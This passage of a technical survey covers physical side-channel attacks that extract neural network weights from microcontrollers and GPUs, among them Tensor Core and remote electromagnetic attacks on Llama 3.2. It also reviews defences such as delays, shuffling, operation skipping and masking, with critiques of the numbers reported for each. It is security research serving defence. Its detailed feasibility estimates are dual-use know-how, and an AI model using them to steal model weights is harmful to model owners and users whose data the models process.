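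Larger networks usually run on GPUs, and the BarraCUDA attack, published in 2025, showed that weights leak there too. It targeted the general-purpose cores of a small GPU for edge devices and modelled the power used by a single thread, one of many instruction streams running in parallel. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) report in *Kraken* that the attack needed millions of traces. The attack targeted an untrained network with random weights, which Qaiss and colleagues consider a poor stand-in for a trained one.

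Kraken is an attack on Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Tensor Cores do even more work at once, so one thread contributes less to the signal. But a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and each instruction in a warp multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs. Horvath and colleagues predicted the number of bit flips in each of the 16 results and added up the predictions. If the results vary independently, this gives the part of the signal that the attacker can predict 16 times the variance, and raises the SNR by at least the same factor.

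The attack can also combine measurements from several moments in the same trace, because several instructions in a convolution use the same weight at different times. Horvath and colleagues added the measurements at two or three of these moments, squared the total and correlated it with the combined prediction. Attacks on masked ciphers combine measurements in a similar way, but here there were no masks, and the aim was only to reduce the number of traces needed.

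The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network with 8-bit weights. Using one moment per trace, it needed an average of either 100,000 or 300,000 traces; *Kraken* gives both figures. When the attack combined three moments, the correct value for one of the weights ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

Each result the attackers predicted depended on four weights, or 32 unknown bits, so they set three of the four inputs to zero, which left one weight with 256 possible values. An attacker can do this in the first layer of an image network, where the inputs are the pixels. In deeper layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which the attacker controls only indirectly.

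Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights from a distance. They placed an antenna a metre from a desktop GPU, with glass in between, while the GPU ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model. They assume the victim is a developer who has adapted a public model by training a small set of additional weights, so the attacker needs to recover only those.

The experiment was much more limited. It assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights that contribute to a result, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. Even then, it took two million recordings. The attack was tested on one weight from each of three first-layer matrices, and the true values ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. Horvath and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

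### Reading neurons, not weights

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to copy a network without measuring the leakage of any weight. The side channel only has to show whether a neuron is on or off, meaning whether the sum entering its ReLU is positive or negative. The attacker works out the rest by choosing inputs.

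Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2. The attacker keeps x₁ at 1 and varies x₂. The neuron is on when x₂ is 0 and off when it is 3, so the attacker tries 1.5 (off), then 0.75 (on), and keeps halving the interval. The search closes in on x₂ = 1, where the total is zero. With x₁ at 3, the same search ends at x₂ = 2. The line through these two points is x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, which gives the weights and the bias up to a common factor.

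The attacker needs only the sign of this factor, because the weights in the next layer can compensate for its size. With the wrong sign, the neuron would be on whenever it should be off. To find the sign, the attacker compares the states of the neurons in a layer and then checks which choice makes the equations for the next layer consistent.

Recovering a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes about 1,000 such points. Once the attacker has solved one layer, that layer's outputs become the known inputs to the next, so a deep network can be solved one layer at a time. The last layer has no ReLU and therefore no switching points, so Coqueret and colleagues trained a replacement for it on the network's answers to their queries. They needed only the final answers, not confidence scores.

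| Network | Weights and biases | Queries (approximate) | Test images on which copy and original agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, two hidden layers | 2,059 | 140,000 | 99.5% |
| Dense, four hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Dense, three hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1 (convolutional) | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the last layer. When Coqueret and colleagues gave the copy of the shortened MobileNetv1 the true last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%. A network trained on the same queries and answers, but without the side channel, agreed with the original MobileNetv1 on only 21.1% of test images. An attacker could also use the copies to prepare further attacks. In most tests on the three larger targets, more than 97% of the manipulated images that fooled the copy also fooled the original.

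However, these results all assume the attacker never misreads a neuron. In measurements on a Cortex-M7, one trace identified a neuron's state correctly 85.9% of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 readings, and a single mistake can make the search end at the wrong point, so with one trace per reading only 0.2% of the points would be correct. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each reading to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96.1%. At 13 traces per query, the largest network would take about 870 million traces.

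The remaining wrong points could still make the solution to the equations wrong. Coqueret and colleagues suggest solving the equations repeatedly for random subsets of the points, but have not tested this. They have shown separately that they can read the neurons and reconstruct the weights from perfect readings, but not that the two steps work together on real traces.

### What a single run gives away

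A single trace can reveal much about a network besides its weights. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye, because each one appears as a series of multiplications followed by an activation function. Their deepest example had hidden layers of six, five and five neurons. The boundaries between layers were hard to see, and finding them required many traces. The team ran CPA twice for a neuron, once assuming it belonged to the current layer and once assuming it belonged to the next, and kept the assumption that gave the higher correlation.

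An attacker can identify an activation function from its running time. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, while softmax, which turns the last layer's totals into probabilities, took more than 700. The sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions, averaged 189 and 185. Batina and colleagues timed each function 2,000 times, but their figures suggest that one run would be enough to recognise ReLU or softmax. Distinguishing the sigmoid from tanh requires many runs, because they differ mainly in how their time varies with the input.

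On the desktop GPU, Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens (words or parts of words) the language model had generated, because each token takes one pass through the network and each pass shows up as a separate block in the recording.

An attacker who knows the weights, for example from a public network, can also recover the input from one trace. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every input, so the chip multiplies each input by many known weights in turn. Batina and colleagues cut a single trace into one piece per multiplication and ran CPA across the pieces, much like a horizontal attack on a key. They needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably, so the method suits networks with a few dozen or more neurons in the first hidden layer. The attack could expose medical records that a hospital's device processes with a public network.

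Some attacks reveal which weights are zero, but the best-documented one needs far more than a single run. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors, which finishes sooner when it multiplies zeros. A program with 1,000 matrix multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when the data contained no zeros and 39,000 when it was all zeros. In the attack, an ordinary program on the same server sent random inputs to a single-layer network and timed the responses. It identified the zeros among 64 weights with a success rate of 60% after five minutes and 100% after 50 minutes. The attack needs no physical access, but it doesn't reveal the values of the nonzero weights.

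### How much one trace can reveal about a weight

No published attack appears to have recovered trained weights from a single inference. A rough calculation shows why this would be difficult in a dense layer, where the chip uses each weight only once per input.

Suppose the attacker learns the Hamming weight of a 32-bit product without any noise. There are only 33 possible results, so one reading can distinguish at most 33 candidates. Results near 16 are much more common than results near 0 or 32, so a reading of a random value gives about 3.5 bits of information on average, enough to reduce the number of candidates about twelvefold. A 32-bit weight that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2 has about 26 bits of uncertainty: 23 in the fraction, two in the exponent and one in the sign. One reading would leave about six million candidates.

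Besides computing the product, the chip loads the weight and updates the running sum, which brings the total to about 11 bits at most. An 8-bit chip moves each of these three numbers as four bytes, and a noise-free reading of a random byte carries about 2.5 bits. The twelve bytes could then give up to 30 bits, so the calculation does not rule out a single-trace attack on such a chip if there is no noise. Three noise-free readings might be enough to recover an 8-bit weight.

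Noise reduces these figures considerably. In Fillo and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between power and Hamming weight reached 0.93 at the best of the five moments they used. This corresponds to an SNR of about 6.4, which limits the information from that moment to 1.4 bits per trace. Gathering 26 bits at that rate would take at least 18 traces, and reliable recovery took 171 in practice. Fillo and colleagues also say that a single trace carries little information.

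ReLU creates a more basic obstacle. Coqueret and colleagues note that in deeper layers about half of the neurons are off on average. In any one run, the chip therefore multiplies about half of the weights in the next dense layer by zero. The product is zero whatever the weight is, so even a perfect measurement reveals nothing about the weight. The attacker needs runs with other inputs that turn on different neurons. Qaiss and colleagues point out that the attacker can never recover a weight from the running sums if its input is always zero, but such a weight has no effect on the network's answers.

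A convolution gives the attacker many more chances to observe each weight in one inference. A 3 × 3 set of weights fits into a 32 × 32 image at 900 positions, so the chip uses each weight 900 times. Fillo and colleagues got one multiplication from each trace, and 263 traces were always enough, which is less than a third of that number. If every use leaked as clearly as in their experiment, a horizontal attack on one trace could in principle recover the weight.

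The attacker would still have to find all 900 moments in the trace and recover the weights in order. Neighbouring parts of a photograph also look alike, so many of the readings would add little new information. In the first layer, the attacker could avoid this by supplying an image of random pixels. Deeper layers usually work on smaller images, so they use each weight fewer times.

Language models also reuse their weights, multiplying each one by a number from every token in the prompt. On a GPU, though, reuse has so far only reduced the number of traces an attack needs. Horvath and colleagues still needed thousands of traces when they combined three moments that depended on the same weight.

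The weights of a binarised network can be hard to recover from one trace, even though each one-bit weight has only two candidates, because chips usually pack many of them into one word and process them together. A perfect Hamming-weight reading of 32 packed weights would again give only about 3.5 of the 32 bits the attacker needs. Joud and colleagues list three attacks that cover binarised networks, of which two used CPA, which combines many traces, and the third used differences in running time.

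## Do random delays, shuffling and skipped operations protect inference?

A designer can borrow random delays and shuffling from cryptography to protect a network's weights. The designer can also make the network skip some operations, which would not work for a cipher, because a network usually still gives the right answer. Researchers have tried all three defences on small microcontrollers, and later work has found weaknesses in each.

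### Random delays in activation functions

Batina and colleagues had identified activation functions by their running time. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to prevent this by adding a random delay to each call of the activation function. They drew the delays from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.2 milliseconds, much wider than the timing differences they wanted to hide. With these delays, plots of running time against input no longer showed a pattern on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller.

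They also ran a TVLA test. For each function, they timed 5,000 runs with one fixed input and 5,000 with random inputs, and the t-value stayed below 4.5. But this test compares inputs within one function, while the attack compares different functions. The test was also unlikely to detect a difference between inputs. With delays this variable, the averages of two groups of 5,000 timings must differ by about 0.28 milliseconds for the t-value to reach 4.5. Without the delays, no input had moved a function's running time more than about 0.08 milliseconds from its average.

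The average times show what the test missed.

| Function | Average without delay (ms) | Average with delay (ms) | Increase (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 | 6.31 | 6.29 |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 | 6.72 | 6.27 |
| Tanh | 0.52 | 6.81 | 6.29 |

The delay doesn't depend on the function, so it raises all three averages by about the same amount and preserves the differences between them. A t-test comparing 5,000 timings of ReLU with 5,000 of the sigmoid would have given a t-value of about 6.5. The measured times varied less than the stated standard deviation suggests, so the true t-value was probably higher.

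Breier and colleagues put the overhead at up to 11% for a neuron with 4,096 inputs, whose multiplications and additions take about 90 milliseconds. The same delay slows smaller neurons by a much larger proportion. It would nearly quadruple the running time of a neuron with 100 inputs, whose arithmetic takes only about 2.3 milliseconds.

The defence covers only the type of activation function. The weights leak earlier, while the neuron multiplies its inputs by them. Each delay shifts where later neurons appear in the trace, but the multiplications within a neuron keep their usual spacing, so an attacker can align each neuron separately.

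All four researchers who proposed the defence later helped to show that it fails. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, built a similar delay on a faster Cortex-M4 and mounted a template attack. They built the templates from 10,000 timings of each delayed function on random inputs. The timings averaged 9.96 microseconds for ReLU, 12.38 for the sigmoid and 14.52 for tanh, with a variance close to 20.5 for each. When they attacked an unknown function, the correct candidate's score was clearly separated from the others after about 2,000 timings.

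These figures imply that the attack should work much sooner. If two functions have averages Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ, an attacker who averages n timings and picks the nearer function is right 99% of the time when

n = (2 · 2.33 · σ / Δ)²

Distinguishing the sigmoid from tanh, the closest pair, would take about 98 timings, compared with about 76 for ReLU and the sigmoid and about 22 for ReLU and tanh.

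The gap probably arises because Tyvodar and colleagues judged success by when the curves on a plot separate, rather than by how often the attacker picks the right function. After 98 timings, the right function scores on average only about 22 points higher than the next best. After 2,000, the difference is more than 400 points, but the scores have fallen to around −8,000, so a plot on that scale would hide the early difference. If the timings depended on one another, the attacker would also need more of them.

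Either figure is small for a real network, because every neuron in a layer calls the activation function once per inference. If the attacker can see each call in the trace, a layer of 100 neurons gives 100 timings in a single run. However, the experiment used evenly spread inputs, and a real layer's inputs are not evenly spread, so the attacker would need templates for more realistic inputs. A designer could double the spread of the delays, which would quadruple the number of timings needed but also roughly double the time lost.

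### Activation functions that always take the same time

Tyvodar and colleagues propose removing the timing differences instead of hiding them. Their version of tanh divides one polynomial by another, using the same sequence of operations for every input. The other curved functions reuse this calculation. The sigmoid, for example, is

sigmoid(x) = ½ · (1 + tanh(x/2))

For inputs beyond about ±4.97, the formula is less accurate than returning 1 or −1. If the program branched there, its running time would again depend on the input. The chip therefore prepares both answers and combines each with a pattern of all ones or all zeros, which keeps one answer and blanks out the other. ReLU needs hardly any computation, so the program adds dummy arithmetic to make it take as long as the other activation functions.

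ReLU, sigmoid and tanh then each took exactly 88 clock cycles for every input tested, compared with about 12, 221 and 403 cycles before. A version that also covers GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, takes 108 cycles. The approximation is off by less than 0.0001 for tanh and by at most about 0.001 for Swish.

For the sigmoid and tanh, this defence is faster than the undefended version, because the standard library's exponential function is slow. In a network that uses only ReLU, the defence adds 76 to 99 cycles per neuron, a small increase for a neuron with hundreds of inputs.

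Equal running times do not guarantee equal power consumption. ReLU's dummy arithmetic may still look different from a real sigmoid in a power trace. Tyvodar and colleagues mainly studied timing, and they tested single functions rather than complete networks. They warn that the cycle counts may change with the processor and that some compiler settings can bring the branches back. The method also does not hide the weights during multiplication.

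### Shuffling the multiplications

A neuron adds up the products of its inputs and weights, and their order does not affect the total, apart from rounding. The chip can therefore do the multiplications in a new random order every time. Brosch, Probst and Sigl did this on a microcontroller in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* and concluded that attacking a commonly used network was no longer feasible in a reasonable time.

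Software usually chooses the order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which works backwards through a list. At each position it draws a random number, divides it by the number of items up to and including that position, and uses the remainder to decide which item to swap in. With the list A, B, C and the random number 7, the remainder after dividing by 3 is 1. Counting from zero, item 1 is B, so B and C swap, giving A, C, B. If the next random number is 4, the remainder after dividing by 2 is 0, so the first two items swap and the final order is C, A, B.

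Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues found in *BLACKJACK* that the division reveals the order. Their processor, a Cortex-M0+, has no division circuit and divides by repeated shifting and subtracting. This takes many cycles, and the running time and power consumption depend on the numbers involved. The attacker already knows the divisor, because it falls by one at each step. Classifiers trained on known divisions identified the random number from a single trace with 100% accuracy.

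The attacker has to recover the order of the multiplications from a single trace, because it changes at every run. Once they know the order for each trace, they can put the multiplications back in their original places and run CPA as if the network had no protection.

Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the algorithm in software. The chip multiplies the random number by a secret number, adds a random multiple of the divisor, and only then divides. It then undoes the secret multiplication with a method that needs no division. If the random number is 10 and the divisor is 7, the remainder should be 3. With a secret number of 3, the chip might calculate 10 · 3 + 2 · 7 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 2. Multiplying that by 5, the inverse of 3 modulo 7, gives 10, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. An attacker who sees the 44 and the 2 still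 needs the secret number to work out the correct remainder.

However, multiplication cannot disguise a remainder of 0, because the result is also 0. If this happens in the first step of the shuffle, an attacker who can read the disguised remainders knows that the first item has moved to the last place, where it stays. The attacker could keep only the runs where this happens, one in N for a layer with N inputs, and would know the position of the first weight in each. Puškáč and colleagues accept that an attacker may learn the disguised remainders, but did not test this attack.

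Reported overheads for shuffling vary widely. Ganesan and colleagues measured 40% to 271% for software shuffling, with an average of 101%. Puškáč and colleagues report only 4% to 10% compared with an unprotected network, even with the repair. The repair adds an overhead of 4% to a shuffled network with 100 neurons per layer and 0.49% to one with 1,000.

Much of the difference comes from how often the chip draws a new order. The software that Ganesan and colleagues measured draws one for every neuron, while the repaired version draws one per layer and uses it for all the neurons. Reusing the order saves time but may help an attacker. If the attacker sets every input but one to zero, the only nonzero product falls at the same position in every neuron. They could then find that input by averaging each position over all the neurons in one trace.

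Ganesan and colleagues moved the shuffling into hardware. Their circuit splits a neuron's weights into 16 ranges, picks a range at random and takes the next weight in it. This avoids arithmetic division and adds only 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the chip's area. But the weights within a range stay in order, so the first multiplication must use the first weight of one of the 16 ranges. In a neuron with 768 weights, each of those 16 weights comes first in about one run in 16, whereas full shuffling would put it first in one run in 768.

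Shuffling can also protect a network's answer. In *Cracking the AI Nut*, Wu, Wu and colleagues studied a chip that chooses among ten digits by checking their scores in turn and remembering the highest so far. Each new highest score shows up in the power trace, so the position of the last one reveals the answer. Shuffling the scores first prevents this, but it does not protect the weights.

### Do M shuffled weights need M! traces?

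Ganesan and colleagues claim that an attacker needs about M! traces to recover M shuffled weights, because the attacker has to account for each of the M! possible orders. For a neuron with 64 weights, they calculate that the attack would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at a rate of 1,000 traces collected and analysed per second.

But an attacker using CPA only needs the signal from one weight to stand out, and doesn't need the order of all the weights. If M weights are shuffled, that one weight can be in only M places. By the rules for random timing, the number of traces should rise by a factor of about M² if the attacker looks at one fixed position and by about M if they sum over all positions. Ganesan and colleagues needed 100 traces without shuffling. With 64 shuffled weights, that estimate rises to about 410,000 traces for a fixed position, or 6,400 with summing. At 1,000 traces a second, collecting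 them would take about seven minutes or six seconds.

Summing suits this attack well if the attacker can choose the inputs. If they vary one input and hold the rest constant, the other products are the same in every run and only their order changes, so together they add a constant to the sum. The sum then varies only with the signal from the target weight and the measurement noise from M positions.

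The chip also stores a running sum after each multiplication. These sums depend on the order, so they add noise that the simple estimate leaves out. Setting the other inputs to zero would remove this noise. According to Puškáč and colleagues, Brosch and colleagues added a measure to prevent that because it would make the attack much easier.

Shuffling the neurons as well causes a bigger problem for the attacker. Each neuron multiplies the varied input by its own weight, so the sum mixes all these weights together. Even an attacker who could separate them would not know which neuron each weight belongs to.

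The published tests do not show whether the M² or the M! estimate is right. Ganesan and colleagues tried CPA on 16 shuffled weights with up to 1,000 traces. Without shuffling, 30 traces were enough to identify the weights, so the M² estimate predicts about 7,700 with shuffling. The attack would therefore have failed under either estimate.

Puškáč and colleagues went further, with seven shuffled weights and 50,000 traces. Their attack needed a few hundred traces without shuffling, so by the M² estimate 10,000 to 25,000 should have been enough with it. The attack still recovered only the sign of the weight, which they attributed to most of the other values in the test being positive. Shuffling therefore protected the weight better than the M² estimate predicts, perhaps because of the running sums. But they searched the positions one at a time and did not sum over them. The failure is not evidence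 for M! either, because 7! times a few hundred is more than a million traces, far more than they used.

### A weight's exponent despite shuffling

The factorial claim is hard to reconcile with an attack on a much larger neuron. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) used 50,000 traces to recover part of a weight from a neuron with 784 shuffled multiplications. Those multiplications can run in 784! different orders, a number with more than 1,900 digits.

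Because TVLA compares only averages, they proposed using the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. It sorts the measurements from both groups into one list and checks whether the groups are evenly mixed all the way along. For two groups of n measurements, the statistic is

A² = (1/n²) · Σ (2n · Mᵢ − n · i)² / (i · (2n − i))

where i runs from 1 to 2n − 1 and Mᵢ is the number of measurements from the first group among the i smallest. If the groups are evenly mixed, about half of the i smallest come from the first group and each term is small. Mikulec and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 11.18 gives the same rate of false alarms as a t-value of 4.5.

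They applied both tests to a neuron protected by the repaired shuffle, on a chip with a Cortex-M4 core. They varied one input, held the other 783 constant and recorded 25,000 traces for each group. In the comparison they show in full, the t-value never crossed its threshold, but the Anderson–Darling statistic crossed its threshold at three points in time.

Three crossings alone are weak evidence of leakage. Each trace has about 108,300 moments, so if the moments were independent, a test with this threshold would give about 0.7 false alarms on average even without leakage. The statistic kept crossing the threshold in all four comparisons once each group had about 20,000 traces, which is stronger evidence.

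Mikulec and colleagues then used the two strongest moments in an attack. They multiplied the measurements at those moments in each trace and correlated the result with the predicted Hamming weight of the product for 10,000 candidate weights. With enough traces, the right exponent ranked first. Two moments chosen with the t-test did not work as well.

The exponent gives a weight's size to within a factor of two. Here it showed that the weight's size was between 0.0625 and 0.125, but did not reveal its sign or any of its 23 fraction bits. The attacker knew beforehand that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5. With candidates spaced 0.0001 apart, this left only 14 possible exponents, so a blind guess would have been right 7% of the time. The experiment covered one weight. Mikulec and colleagues averaged the results over ten random orderings of the traces, but at 50,000 traces all ten orderings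 contain the same data, so the final result comes from a single trial.

The timing of the two moments may also explain why shuffling did not help. One was near the start of the neuron's computation and the other near the end, when the chip had almost finished adding up the products. Shuffling cannot hide the final total, which changes with the varied input but is practically the same whatever order the products are added in. The attack multiplied the measurements without first subtracting their averages, so a leak at the later moment alone could have produced the correlation. Mikulec and colleagues did not test this explanation.

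### Skipping operations at random

Image classifiers can often recognise a picture with many of its pixels missing. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) uses this tolerance as a defence. For each inference, the chip picks some pixels at random and skips the multiply-accumulate (MAC) steps that would use them. The defence covers only the first layer, because an attacker who works through the network layer by layer needs the first layer's outputs to attack the second.

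Skipping a step makes the later steps appear earlier in the trace, just as a random delay would make them appear later. It also changes the running sum, so the attacker can no longer predict its value. When the chip reaches the third weight, the sum may contain the first product, the second, both or neither. If the chip keeps each pixel with probability ½, it carries out the third step with any given one of these sums in one trace out of eight. An attacker who predicts only one of the sums needs about 8², or 64, times as many traces as without skipping.

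For the j-th weight and a probability p of keeping each pixel, the general factor is

R = 1 / (p² · max(p, 1 − p)²⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

With p = ½, R is 4ʲ, which passes 1,000 at the fifth weight. Ding and colleagues consider a factor of 1,000 enough to stop an attack in practice, and they accept the loss of the first few weights. They measured how much the signal weakened for a known weight on a Cortex-M4, and the results matched the formula well.

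The exponential growth depends on the attacker not knowing the running sum. But Ding and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the inputs. If the attacker sets every pixel but one to zero, the skipped products would have been zero anyway, so skipping them doesn't change the sum, and only the timing remains uncertain. By the 1/p² rule, the 101st weight would then take about 630 times as many traces, rather than the 4¹⁰¹ (about 6 × 10⁶⁰) times given by the formula.

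A single product does not always identify a weight. Ding and colleagues note that most 8-bit weights share their pattern of Hamming weights with others, so the attacker would need further measurements to tell those weights apart. They discuss a stronger attacker who combines evidence from different sets of skipped steps, but treat this attack as theoretical.

Skipping pixels also makes the network less accurate, so Ding and colleagues trained a map of important pixels that the chip never skips. On a set of small colour photographs, a network that kept 70% of the pixels at random lost 3.48% of its accuracy. When the map protected 40% of the pixels and the chip kept half of the rest, which is also 70% in total, the loss fell to 1.72%. The running time rose by 0.61%. The important pixels were mostly near the centre and the chip starts at a corner, so it usually passes many skippable pixels before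 it reaches an important one.

### Seeing which operations the chip skipped

The attack in *Double Strike* exploits the difference between skipped and executed steps in the chip's power trace. Ding and colleagues had not published their code, so the attackers wrote their own version from the description. For each pixel, the program checks whether the pixel is important and, if not, checks a random bit to decide whether to skip it. The three possible outcomes take different paths through the program, and each leaves a pattern of a different length and shape in the trace.

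The attackers slide the three patterns along each trace and label every step with the one that fits best. They cut out the steps for important pixels and join them, which realigns the traces. The labels also show which products went into the running sum, so the attackers can predict it correctly and run ordinary CPA. Durvaux and colleagues had removed delay loops from AES traces in much the same way, but here the attackers must also work out how the skipped steps changed the values.

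The test network had five neurons in its first layer, each with 32 inputs. The attackers targeted seven weights per neuron and skipped unimportant pixels half the time.

| Attack, with up to 50,000 traces | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| CPA on the protected network | 3 of 25 |
| CPA after labelling and realigning the traces | 24 of 25 |

The improved attack missed only one weight. CPA also failed to recover that weight from the unprotected network, so the defence probably did not cause the miss.

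The attack also recovered all ten of the unimportant weights it targeted, although the attackers had cut the corresponding steps out of the traces. The chip still leaked each of these weights during the next step, which happened to belong to an important pixel. Recovery would be harder if several skippable steps lay in between, because the number of traces needed doubles with each one.

These results come from conditions that favoured the attackers. For each weight, they assumed they already knew all the earlier weights in the neuron, so no mistake could carry over. They also used a slow chip on a board designed for power measurements, and the labelling depends on clean traces. Ding and colleagues' original program might leave different patterns, but their paper describes the same kind of conditional checks.

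Removing the branches would not be enough. *Double Strike* outlines a version in which the program calculates the address of either a routine that multiplies or one that does nothing, and always jumps to it in the same way. The two routines still look different in the trace. Important steps look the same as unimportant ones that the chip carries out, but the chip never skips the important steps, so the attacker can find them by comparing traces. With a skipping rate of one half, the chance that a given unimportant step occurs in all of 20 traces is about one in a million.

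A chip could instead carry out every multiplication and discard some of the results. If the discarded steps looked exactly like the others, the attacker could not tell which products were missing from the sum. But the chip would no longer save time, and each operation would again occur at the same point in every trace.

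## Can a neural network be masked, and what does it cost?

Designers can also mask a network, so that an attacker who knows the inputs can no longer predict the running sum.

Weighted sums suit masking well because they are linear, which lets a chip compute them separately on each arithmetic share. Comparisons are much harder to mask. An image classifier needs them for ReLU, which compares a total with zero, and for the last step, which picks the class with the highest score.

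### One neuron on two shares

The neuron in the earlier example has inputs 2 and 3, weights 5 and −4, and a bias of 1. Its total is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The chip uses 8-bit numbers that wrap round at 256, so the numbers from 128 to 255 represent negative values, with 255 representing −1.

The chip draws the random masks 100 and 50 and subtracts them from the inputs. This gives −98, which wraps to 158, and −47, which wraps to 209. The chip then computes the weighted sum twice, once on the masks and once on the masked inputs, and adds the bias only the first time:

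5 · 100 − 4 · 50 + 1 = 301, which wraps to 45

5 · 158 − 4 · 209 = −46, which wraps to 210

| Step | First share | Second share | Shares added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 100 | 158 | 2 |
| Second input | 50 | 209 | 3 |
| Weighted sum and bias | 45 | 210 | 255, which stands for −1 |
| ReLU on each share separately | 45 | 0 | 45 (the right answer is 0) |

The weighted sum comes out correctly. Both of its shares are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so an attacker who guesses the weights cannot predict either share.

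The scheme doesn't work for ReLU, because ReLU can't be applied to each share separately. A chip that did so would keep 45 and turn 210, which stands for −46, into 0. The sign of the total depends on both shares, but adding them to check it would leak the real total.

To find the sign of the total, the chip has to work out the top bit from the bits of both shares. That bit depends on the carry from the seven bits below it, and each carry takes at least one masked AND with a fresh random bit. The chip therefore switches to Boolean shares for ReLU and back to arithmetic shares for the next layer. Choosing a class also requires finding signs, because one score is higher than another when their difference is positive.

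### The sign bit that leaked

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) describes the first neural network hardware with a defence against power analysis. The network runs on a reconfigurable chip and recognises handwritten digits, using three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. All the weights are +1 or −1, so multiplying by a weight either keeps a number or negates it. The activation function returns only the sign of the total.

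In the worked example, the second share hides the input only because the numbers wrap round. MaskedNet's adders use ordinary subtraction, so the second share can be negative, and its sign depends on the input. With masks from 0 to 255, a pixel of 200 gives a negative share for 55 of the 256 masks, while a pixel of 10 gives a negative share for 245. The same problem affects the sums that the chip builds from these shares, and those sums depend on the weights.

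Dubey and colleagues dealt with the sign bits by hiding. The chip computes each sign bit together with its opposite and resets both wires to zero before every step. One of the two wires then switches whatever the sign is, so the power consumption should stay about the same. Masking protects everything else. A chain of 19 small masked tables works out the carries for the activation function. To compare two scores a and b, the chip finds the sign of

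(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁)

which is positive when a is larger, so it never adds the two shares of the same score.

CPA succeeded after about 200 traces with the random-number generator switched off, but failed after 100,000 with it on. The design has only two shares, though, and a second-order attack, which also uses the variance of the signal, succeeded against the activation function after about 3,700 traces. A comparison of averages also revealed the balanced sign bits after about 40,000 traces.

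Comparing 200 with 100,000 traces also makes the test seem to cover the weights better than it does. In another experiment in the paper, CPA on the unprotected adders took 40,000 to 45,000 traces to identify four weights, so 100,000 is only a little more than twice what that attack needed.

### Masking every gate

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) removed the weak point by using Boolean shares throughout. Every addition becomes a series of XOR and masked AND gates, with registers between the steps to limit glitches. The sign bit needs no separate treatment because all bits have the same protection.

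A masked 20-bit addition takes 100 clock cycles instead of one. A neuron can't add its next product until the previous sum is ready, so the adder would be mostly idle in a simple design. BoMaNet works on 101 neurons in rotation and starts an addition for a different one in each cycle. This keeps the adder busy, and an inference takes only 3.5% longer than on the unmasked version.

The chip needs 5.9 times as much logic, and about two-thirds of the added logic stores the 101 unfinished sums. The masked adder accounts for only 12% to 16%.

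The 3.5% also depends on the unmasked version of BoMaNet being slow. It performs one addition at a time, while MaskedNet performs hundreds at once. Even with masking, MaskedNet needs only about 1/400 as many clock cycles per image as BoMaNet, but it uses about five times as much logic.

A t-test on two million traces of BoMaNet found leakage only while the chip loaded the input pixels, which Dubey and colleagues say does not expose the weights. Recording the traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes. The design is again first-order. A second-order test on a million traces of the whole network found no leakage, but a second-order test on 32 copies of a single masked gate found clear leakage with 500,000 traces.

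In a follow-up, *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) used faster adders and reduced the product of the masked design's area and running time from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unmasked design. They also added shuffling, which impeded a straightforward second-order attack.

### Changing the network to suit the mask

A cipher has to follow its standard exactly, but a developer can change and retrain a neural network. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained binary networks whose sums wrap round at a fixed number K, as in the worked example. This allows arithmetic masking without the sign leak.

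K must be large enough that a positive sum never wraps into the range that represents negative numbers. The network got 35.86% of handwritten digits wrong with K = 2¹³ and 1.23% wrong with K = 2¹⁵, compared with 0.96% for an ordinary binary network. On a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 88.60% to 87.83%.

Arithmetic shares save hardware and random bits in the additions. With Boolean shares, a masked 15-bit adder takes about 716 look-up tables (the small blocks from which reconfigurable chips build their logic), 788 flip-flops (which store one bit each) and 45 random bits per cycle. With arithmetic shares, the chip only needs a second ordinary adder, which takes five to ten look-up tables, and 15 random bits. ModuloNET loses part of this saving because it still needs Boolean shares for the activation function and the final choice, as well as circuits to convert between the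 two kinds of shares.

All three designs have two shares and recognise handwritten digits. The arrows in the table lead from the unmasked to the masked version.

| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet | ModuloNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 → 7,248 | 2.85 → 2.94 million | 2.91 → 2.91 million |
| Look-up tables | 20,296 → 55,508 | 1,833 → 9,833 | 1,833 → 5,635 |
| Flip-flops | 18,733 → 33,290 | 1,125 → 7,624 | 1,125 → 5,009 |
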